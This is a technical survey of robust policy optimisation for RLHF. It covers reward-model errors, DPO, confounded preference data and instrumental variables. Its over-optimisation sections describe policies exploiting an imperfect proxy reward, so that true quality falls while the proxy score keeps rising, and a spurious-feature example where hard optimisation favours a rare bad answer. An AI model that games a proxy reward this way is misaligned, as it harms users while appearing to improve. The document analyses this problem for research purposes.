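# Robust policy optimisation when the reward model is wrong and preference data are confounded

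## How models are trained on human preferences, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. They then ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

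The score is an estimate of what people value. It can be wrong because people do not choose as the fitted formula assumes, or because an unrecorded factor influenced their choices. Robust policy optimisation is an attempt to choose a policy that performs acceptably even when the score is wrong. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and here it is the language model itself.

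### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that positions change, so it is worth checking. The annotator prefers the second answer. Training uses this comparison as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, with no record of who chose or why.

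To turn triples into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have a reward gap of 0, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Developers fit the reward model by finding the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the data. In practice, they take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number.

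Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice.

### From a score to a policy

The developers now want answers with high scores, but they do not want the model to wander far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before preference training. The reward model has seen comparisons only of answers like those the reference policy gives, and its scores elsewhere are guesses. So they maximise expected reward minus a penalty:

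$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more weight on answers the reference rarely gives. Moving all the probability onto an answer that the reference gives 2% of the time produces a divergence of $\log 50$, about 3.9. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward.

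This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt and put both terms under one average: the objective is the mean, over the policy's answers, of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. That equals $-\beta$ times the mean of $\log\big[\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big]$. The denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$, with

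$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy and KL is never negative, the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. Perfect training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets round it. Take logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward. An answer's reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at that answer, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone. With $h_\pi(y)$ as shorthand for $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$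 at answer $y$, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(y_w) - h_\pi(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Developers can minimise this directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy still contains an implicit reward, $h_\pi$, which inherits every error in the comparisons.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if, for every pair, $\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$ exceeds $-\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)/\beta$. The cancellation above does not need that condition, but the condition is useful for finding the pairs on which the optimum $\pi^*$ still favours the worse answer, because those pairs fail it. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the better answer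 by $e^2\approx 7.4$. If the reference policy gave the better answer odds of 1 to 20, training raises them to about 7.4 to 20, so it remains the rarer answer under either method.

### Four sources of error

Only one of the four errors below, a shortage of comparisons, disappears simply because more data arrive.

Suppose 70% of people would choose answer A over answer B. A majority of three randomly chosen people would pick B about 22% of the time, but a majority of a hundred almost never would. The error in an estimated choice probability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ independent comparisons, so four times the data halves it.

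Random label noise behaves differently. Say 90% of people prefer A, but one label in five flips at random through misclicks and inattention. The recorded share is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. More data will settle the 74% ever more exactly without bringing back the 90%. For a single pair the order survives as long as fewer than half the labels flip. A developer who knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ can also undo the damage; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected DPO loss,

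$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and breaks down at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the labels hold no information. The catch is knowing $\varepsilon$. A careless annotator and a small difference in quality can leave the same trace: in the simulated annotators of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise setting has exactly the effect of halving every reward gap, and a pair that got the correct label 90% of the time now gets it 75% of the time.

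Still, purely random noise does fairly little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 0.843 when models were trained on clean labels to 0.804, 0.757 and 0.722 with 25%, 50% and 75% random noise. It fell to roughly chance (0.532) only when all the labels were random.

A wrong model family is worse, because the learned reward can be wrong even when the data are perfect and unlimited. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting then yields the member of the assumed family closest in KL divergence to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Two teams that ask the same population about different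 pairs can therefore end up with different rewards, however many people they ask. If the family contains the true probabilities, fitting recovers them on the pairs that people compared.

The policy family can also be too narrow. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Each answer starts with probability one third. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and A wins most of them, so DPO raises $\theta$. This also makes B, the best answer, less likely. Gopalan and colleagues prove this reversal for a heavy KL penalty. Working the example through with $\beta=1$ gives $\theta$ near 1, which lowers the probability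 of B from 0.33 to 0.09 and the average true reward from 2 to about 1.85. Maximising the true reward minus the penalty within the same family could not have lowered the average true reward, because the family includes the reference policy. Adding comparisons that involve B would change the result, but adding more between A and C would not.

The last error, confounding, comes from hidden influences on who judges what. For example, experts and novices might each make up half of a coding assistant's users. If experts choose a terse answer over a long one 80% of the time and novices do so 30% of the time, the terse answer wins 55% of comparisons across all users. But if novices supply 90% of the labels, because they ask most of the questions on which the developers collect feedback, the recorded share is 35%. Collecting more labels the same way would make the 35% estimate more precise without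 bringing it closer to 55%. Confounding cannot be detected from the prompt, winner and loser recorded for each comparison.

### Over-optimisation

Errors in a reward model do harm when a policy is optimised against it. The standard demonstration is an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward after the true reward has begun to fall.

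The gold score followed a simple function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the function was $d\,(a - b\,d)$. For reinforcement learning, it was $d\,(a - b\log d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d=a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

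More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier on the same gold-score curve, and did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. Rafailov et al. (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar decline with DPO and related methods, often before training had gone through the data once.

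How far it is worth training depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bounds the gain in true reward for an idealised case in which answers have independent, normally distributed rewards. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$. Raising the KL budget much beyond $\log M$ adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the paper's experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the square-root-of-log curve explained 95% or more of the variation in peak gold reward in nearly every setting. The curve still fitted well when Bradley–Terry noise reversed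 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ curve fits about as well, so the exact exponent is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly with data.

Both experiments use one fixed judge. They include errors from scarce data, noise and proxies too small to match the gold model, but not from hidden factors that influence who judges what. Results with real preference data could well be worse than these curves suggest.

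### How optimisation amplifies a spurious feature

Noise in the proxy is not always enough to make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, but the expected true reward keeps rising. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one tied to features of the answers that training can make more common.

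Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a formal account of one such error. Let $q$ be the probability that an answer is truly acceptable and $s$ a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, such as a confident tone. The learned reward mixes them, $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Put this into the formula for $\pi^*$, and each answer's old probability gets multiplied by $e^{\alpha q/\beta}\,e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}$. Now group the answers by their true quality. Proposition 6 of the paper states that training multiplies the total probability of answers of quality $q$ by a factor proportional to

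$$e^{\alpha q/\beta}\; m(q), \qquad m(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}\,\big|\,q\big].$$

The first factor favours good answers. The second, $m(q)$, is an average of exponentials, so as $\beta$ shrinks, the largest value of $s$ increasingly dominates it, however rare the answers with that value are. If $m$ is flat or rises with $q$, training still helps. If the most extreme values of $s$ occur among bad answers, hard optimisation shifts the policy towards those answers.

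Gans's worked example has three answers, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and $\alpha=0.6$. The learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the third answer, which is both the rarest and the worst, scores highest by 0.02. This error is hard to see on the reference policy's own answers, where learned reward and true acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88. The table shows how the exact optimum $\pi^*$ changes as the penalty weakens.

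| $\beta$ | Probability of the good answer | Probability of the rare, worst answer | KL from reference | Learned reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
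| towards 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Gans reports the values at the two ends of the table, 0.743 and 0.4. The rows between them show the same rise and fall as the gold score in the experiments, although this example has only three answers and one misleading feature. The learned reward increases with every row. A developer who could see the last column would stop near $\beta=0.035$, but the developer sees only $r$, and many different combinations of $q$ and $s$ produce the same $r$.

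### The decision problem

A developer therefore has to commit to one policy while several reward functions remain plausible. Let $\mathcal{U}$, the uncertainty set, collect them. The value of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $r$, written $J_r(\pi)$, is the average reward that its answers earn under $r$. Its regret under $r$ is the shortfall of that value against the value of the best policy for the same $r$. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pose the choice in terms of regret:

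$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{U}}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big].$$

The developer must choose $\pi$ before learning which $r$ is true, so $\pi$ cannot depend on $r$, although the comparison policy $\pi'$ can. Replacing the expression in brackets with $-J_r(\pi)$ gives the other common criterion, worst-case value, which can favour a different policy.

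## Unmeasured confounding in preference data

A developer who must choose a policy before learning the true reward needs to know how misleading the recorded choices could be. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, defines confounding precisely enough to work with.

### A comparison as an experiment

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar, 2025) treats each labelled comparison as an experiment. The treatment is the prompt and its two answers, $t=(x,y_1,y_2)$. The outcome is the label $L$, which is 1 if the person picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Each person has a potential outcome $L(t)$ for every possible treatment, which is the label they would give if they judged that comparison. Almost all of these potential outcomes are unobserved, because each annotator judges only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons.

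The developer wants $\mathbb{E}[L(t)]$, the share of the population that would pick $y_1$ if everyone judged $t$. The log contains only the choices of people who did judge it, $\mathbb{E}[L\mid T=t]$. Two steps connect them:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(t)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[L(t)\mid T=t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[L\mid T=t].$$

The first equality requires unconfoundedness, meaning that $L(t)$ is independent of $T$, so the people who judged $t$ have the same distribution of $L(t)$ as everyone else. The second requires consistency, meaning that the label a person recorded for $t$ is their $L(t)$ and that the same prompt and answers always pose the same question. Both equalities also require positivity, $P(T=t)>0$, because otherwise the log contains no labels for $t$.

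Taken literally, positivity fails almost everywhere because free-text prompts rarely repeat. A reward model compensates by treating comparisons with similar features as alike, so in practice the data must have enough variety in those features.

Developers who record some characteristic $C$ of the annotator, such as their profession, can manage with a weaker assumption. It is enough that within each group, what people judge is unrelated to how they would judge it. Then

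$$\mathbb{E}[L(t)] = \sum_c P(C=c)\,\mathbb{E}[L\mid T=t,\,C=c],$$

provided that somebody from every group judged $t$.

Consistency can fail unnoticed. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, reworded the question, trained people to follow a particular preference model, or showed them quantities that are normally hidden. They did not try to change what people valued, but each kind of intervention moved stated preferences significantly closer to at least one preference model. If two vendors word the question differently, $L(t)$ stands for two different potential outcomes, and estimates from the pooled log blend the two.

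Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary labels are wrong. The result does make it less plausible that each person has one fixed $L(t)$ that any reasonable questionnaire would reveal.

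### Experts, novices and jargon

Suppose half of an assistant's users are experts and half are novices, but experts write 90% of the technical prompts, and all users judge the answers to their own prompts. On technical prompts, 80% of experts and 10% of novices prefer a jargon-heavy answer to a plain one. In the log, the jargon-heavy answer wins $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=73\%$ of these comparisons. If the developers had assigned judges at random from all users, it would have won $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.1=45\%$.

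Consistency and positivity both hold here. Unconfoundedness fails, and the size of the error has a simple form:

$$0.73-0.45 = (0.9-0.5)\times(0.8-0.1) = 0.28.$$

The first bracket is the excess of experts among the judges, and the second is the difference between how experts and novices judge. The error is zero if either bracket is zero.

An error of 28 percentage points reverses the sign of the reward difference here. The Bradley–Terry model gives the jargon-heavy answer an advantage of 0.99 when fitted to the log, but a disadvantage of 0.20 when fitted to labels from randomly assigned judges. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability and the KL penalty is $\beta=0.5$, exact training on the log produces the jargon-heavy answer 88% of the time, compared with 40% for the randomised labels.

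If the developers had recorded who was an expert, they could have recovered the 45% from the same log by weighting the two groups equally. Novices made only a tenth of the technical comparisons, so the estimate would be noisier, but it would converge to the right value with more data. This fails if experts write *all* the technical prompts. The log then contains no novice preferences on those prompts, and the share for all users could lie anywhere from 40% to 90%, even if everyone's expertise is recorded.

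### When the logged figure is the right target

An obvious reply is that experts will still write most of the technical prompts after deployment. If nine in ten of the people who receive these answers are experts, 73% of the recipients want the jargon, and a developer who trains on the 45% figure will disappoint most of them.

This seems right but incomplete. It changes the question from what all users would prefer to what the senders of this prompt would prefer. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) suits this second question because it defines the prompt as the context and only the pair of answers as the treatment. With the prompt fixed, a link between users and prompts no longer biases the estimate, but a link between users and the answers they compare still does.

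So the logged figure is the right target when the developer wants to serve whoever sends the prompt, the same mix of people will send it in future, and the answers people compared did not depend on who they were.

The mix of people may well change, because an assistant that gets better at technical questions will attract novices who used to look elsewhere. The table holds each group's preferences fixed and varies only the share of experts among the people who send technical prompts.

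| Experts' share | Share preferring the jargon-heavy answer | Fitted reward advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 57% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 10% | 17% | −1.59 |

The majority preference turns against jargon once experts make up less than four sevenths of the senders. A reward model trained on the old log would still favour jargon, because it has learned to associate the preference for jargon with technical prompts instead of with the experts who hold it.

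The answers shown can also depend on the user. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote an opening prompt and rated answers from up to four models. The highest-rated model then supplied both answers at every later turn, so the later pairs depend on the participant's earlier tastes. Suppose experts and novices send a follow-up question equally often, but experts' earlier ratings make them nine times as likely to see a pair with a jargon-heavy answer. The jargon-heavy answer again wins 73% of the logged comparisons, although only 45% of the people sending that question want jargon. A developer can adjust for this if the earlier ratings are kept, but not if the data contain only the prompt, winner and loser.

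Kirk and colleagues' data also give some idea of how strongly users and prompts are linked. They sorted the opening prompts of 1,500 people into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted the topic. Some links were significant, but people of varied backgrounds had written prompts on every topic. The 90% in the example is therefore probably too high for demographic groups, although the link with expertise may well be stronger. The test also concerns only the first bracket of the formula, which describes who judges which prompts. Most developers could not repeat the test on their own data, because few datasets have the features that personalised preference learning requires (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

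The reply is weakest where hired annotators judge prompts that other people wrote. Any correlation in the log is then between annotators and prompts, and no deployment reproduces it. It may arise, for example, because a vendor sends medical questions to one office and coding questions to another. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between annotators can produce a policy that suits the target population badly. A developer has to specify that population before anyone can decide whether 73% or 45% is wrong.

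### Disagreement, noise and surface features

People can disagree without any confounding. If developers assign judges at random and the judges split 45 to 55, the developers can estimate that split correctly from the log. They would still have to decide whether one average should guide training, but that is a question about aggregation, which they would face even with perfect data.

Random label noise that flips fewer than half the labels cannot move a preference share across 50%, but confounding raised one from 45% to 73%. Asking the same people again can reveal noise but not confounding, which shows up only when different people judge the same comparisons.

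The harm from wrong labels also depends on which pairs they affect. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest reward margins left the signal mostly intact, while swapping the same number on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller of Wu's two reward models, the large-margin swaps reversed the ranking of 23% of pairs and the close-pair swaps reversed 40%. A small influence from mood or wording is also most likely to change someone's choice when the pair is close.

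Reliance on length is a different problem, because an answer's length is part of the answer and so part of the treatment. If people favour longer answers, randomly assigned judges will favour them too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five such features: length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. A developer may have good reason not to reward these features, but knowing who the judges were would not remove the preference for them. Papers often call this confounding as well. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, told their models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not confound preferences.

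In practice, noise and surface features can still affect the same reward model. When Wu swapped half of all labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn, the scores' correlation with length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 on clean labels.

A subtler problem arises when two qualities nearly always occur together. Suppose the more truthful answer also follows the instructions better in 95% of pairs, and people care only about truth. A reward model that scores only instruction-following will predict 95% of the choices but be wrong on every pair where the two qualities conflict. The cause is a lack of variety in the data, not an error by the judges, so this is a failure of positivity at the level of features.

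Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar examined this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. Reward models trained on data in which the two scores were correlated generalised poorly to pairs that did not follow this pattern. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much, because very few of them would show which of the two qualities explained the preferences.

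### When the objective follows the prompt

HH-RLHF has a confounder built into its design. Annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The helpfulness prompts are mostly ordinary requests, while many of the harmlessness prompts try to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The objective is therefore related to both the prompt and the judgement, and anyone who pools the two parts without recording it leaves it as an unmeasured confounder.

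*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) measured one harmful effect of pooling preference data collected under different objectives. It tested scoring functions on jailbreaks, prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. The function trained on the pooled data, with no record of the objective, scored the harmful answer higher about 25% of the time.

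Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar used an augmented version of the dataset from that work to test how well a reward model does when it *is* told the objective. A parameter $\rho$ set how closely the objective followed the type of prompt. At $\rho=1$, ordinary requests always came with the helpfulness objective and provocative ones with harmlessness. Lower values mixed in mismatched cases, such as a provocative prompt with answers judged for helpfulness. These cases are the real test, because the model can't reliably infer the objective from the prompt.

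They compared three architectures. The base model was a standard reward model that took the objective as an extra input. The multihead model computed one shared representation of the prompt and answer and passed it to a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, while the representation was trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to keep the helpfulness score from depending on signs that a prompt is the kind people usually judge for helpfulness.

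At $\rho=1$, accuracy on the mismatched cases was just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%. As $\rho$ fell, mismatched cases entered the training data and accuracy on them rose. The adversarial design helped the model generalise from these cases. No architecture could do much at $\rho=1$ because the data contain no helpfulness judgement of a provocative prompt, just as a record of expertise is no use when experts write every technical prompt.

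The objective, which is the confounder here, was observed throughout the experiment. The multihead model uses it to choose an output and the adversary learns to predict it, so a developer could build neither without recording it. The experiment therefore doesn't solve hidden confounding, but it is good evidence that a known confounder does damage when it is too strongly correlated with the prompts, and that even a modest number of mismatched comparisons helps.

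### A rater's passing state

A hidden factor can be a temporary state rather than a lasting trait. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that raters under sustained strain from hours of distressing material come to favour answers that validate the user's feelings at once and put off any practical advice.

In the simplest model, a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring the validating answer by $\delta$. The recorded share of labels favouring that answer moves from $p_0$ to $p_0+f\delta$. With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, an even split becomes 53%, and the fitted reward gap moves from 0 to 0.12. This small shift is enough for an optimal policy with $\beta=0.1$ to multiply the odds of the validating answer by $e^{0.12/0.1}\approx 3.3$.

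Collecting more labels does not shrink the average shift $f\delta$. When strain affects many raters at once, their labels become correlated. This correlation does not change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate because the labels carry less independent information. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the labels are worth about as much as those of 48 independent raters. All of these values are illustrative.

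Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call it a confound whenever a label reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgement. In the stricter sense, an unmeasured confounder must also be correlated with what the rater judges. Suppose strain affects 20% of all labels but 60% of those on prompts about personal crises, because a vendor gives such prompts to people who have just finished moderating violent content. With the same $\delta$, the logged share on crisis prompts is 9 points too high. Assigning raters at random would reduce the error to 3 points. The remaining 3 points come from having strained raters in the pool at all, which is a matter of working conditions. If the crisis prompts themselves cause the strain, random assignment won't remove it, because the strain is then an effect of the treatment.

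Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have so far proposed a hypothesis and a way to test it, but they have no data from raters. Their case for strain rests mainly on content moderation and safety labelling, where the evidence of psychological harm is much stronger than in preference ranking. Their most direct prediction is that raters favour validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content increases, but testing this requires records that only companies and their vendors hold.

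They also plan a pilot that anyone could run, but they report no results from it. It would give 200 prompts to versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, from three successive training stages, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. This would test whether the measurements are reliable and detect differences between types of prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it could not show that strained raters caused any pattern it found. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the newly generated comparisons in Tulu's preference training, so a positive result might reflect GPT-4o's tendencies. An experiment that assigned raters to neutral or stressful conditions could test whether strain is the cause, though it would need ethical review.

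### Instrumental variables

When nobody recorded the confounder, it sometimes helps to find a source of chance that changes which answers people see. Economists call this an instrumental variable. It must actually change the answers, it must be unrelated to the hidden factor, and it must affect people's judgements *only* by changing the answers. For an instrument $Z$, a treatment $D$ and an outcome $Y$, the estimate is

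$$\hat\tau = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D)}.$$

If $Z$ is a coin toss, this is the toss's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the treatment. The hidden factor drops out because it is the same, on average, for heads and tails.

It is easy to name candidate instruments but hard to show that they are valid. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) suggests randomly assigning response templates that constrain an answer's format independently of its content, in order to estimate the effect of true quality on preference, free of surface features. The paper presents no data for this proposal, and the templates seem to violate the requirement that an instrument affect preference only through quality. A template that changes only the format affects preference through the format. Such templates would be better suited to measuring how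 much format matters.

Even a valid instrument may estimate a different effect from the one the developer wants to know. Suppose again that experts and novices are equally numerous, and that each user approves or disapproves of a single answer. A jargon-heavy answer pleases 80% of experts and 10% of novices, and a plain one pleases half of each group. Jargon therefore raises approval by 30 points among experts and lowers it by 40 among novices, an average loss of 5 points. Suppose also that a random setting raises the chance of a jargon-heavy answer from 60% to 90% for experts, but only from 10% to 20% for novices. Overall, approval rises by 2.5 points and the use of jargon by 20, and dividing the first by the second gives an estimated *gain* of 12.5 points. The estimate has the wrong sign for the population, even though all three conditions hold, because the setting mostly changed what experts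 saw. A setting that increased jargon by the same amount in both groups would have given the correct average loss of 5 points.

Frauen and colleagues point to *Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia and colleagues, 2024) for a working method. The paper describes an instrumental-variable framework for removing confounding during alignment. The confounding lies in the training text and the prompt, which can push a language model towards toxic or otherwise biased output. The reward model serves as the instrument, an external signal that intervenes on the language model. The method gives more weight in training to examples where the reward differs most between the original model's output and the current model's. In the peer-review record, ACL ARR's *Meta Review of Paper1770 by Area Chair mboG* (2024), a reviewer asks whether this amounts to rescaling the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm,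 for each example. Xia and colleagues agree that it can be seen this way, and regard their causal account of text generation as a further contribution.

On a benchmark of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the new weights lowered the toxicity score from 0.083 with ordinary PPO to 0.049, with about the same fluency. The models were GPT-2 and T5, which were small even at the time.

The causal reading relies on the strong assumption that the reward model is free of the hidden factors it is meant to correct. That may be tolerable when the reward is a toxicity classifier and the bias comes from the training text. The assumption fails when the reward model learned from confounded preferences, as in the jargon example, because the supposed instrument is itself the source of the error. Giving more weight to examples where the reward changes most would then push the policy towards jargon faster.

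A usable instrument for preference data would have to come from how developers collect the data, such as by randomly choosing which prompts the interface suggests to each user. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) listed instrumental variables for RLHF as a future direction. Without an instrument, Frauen and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis and partial identification, which replace the single estimate with a range whose width depends on how strong a hidden confounder the developer allows for.

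## What anonymous comparisons leave undetermined, and what that can cost

Even if developers assign judges to prompts at random, which removes confounding through prompt choice, they still can't tell from the log which answer has the higher average reward. Each label records which answer a judge chose, but not how strongly the judge preferred it.

### One preference share, two opposite averages

Two populations can choose answer A over answer B equally often but differ in which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose everyone in a uniform population favours A by 0.41 reward units, while in a split population 90% of people favour A by 0.69 and the other 10% favour B by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 60% of comparisons in both. In the split population, the majority picks A two times in three and the minority almost never does, so A's win rate is $0.9\times0.667\approx0.60$.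 But the average reward gap in A's favour is 0.41 in the uniform population and $0.9\times0.69-0.1\times10=-0.38$ in the split one, where B is better on average.

If each person gives one label and the logs contain no names, both populations produce the same distribution of logs, however many labels the developers collect. Any method will therefore choose A with the same probability for both, so it cannot do better than a coin toss on both populations at once.

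Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They sort people into annotator types, groups that share one reward function. Type $u$ gets reward $r(y;u)$ from answer $y$, and $\bar r(y)$ is the average reward over types, weighted by their shares of the population. They show that, with at least two answers, at least two types and a continuous preference model, no method can learn the ranking by $\bar r$ without information about the annotators (Proposition 5.1). This holds even though learning only requires a method to output the right ranking with a probability some fixed margin $\varepsilon$ above chance, from a number of comparisons that may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\bar r$.

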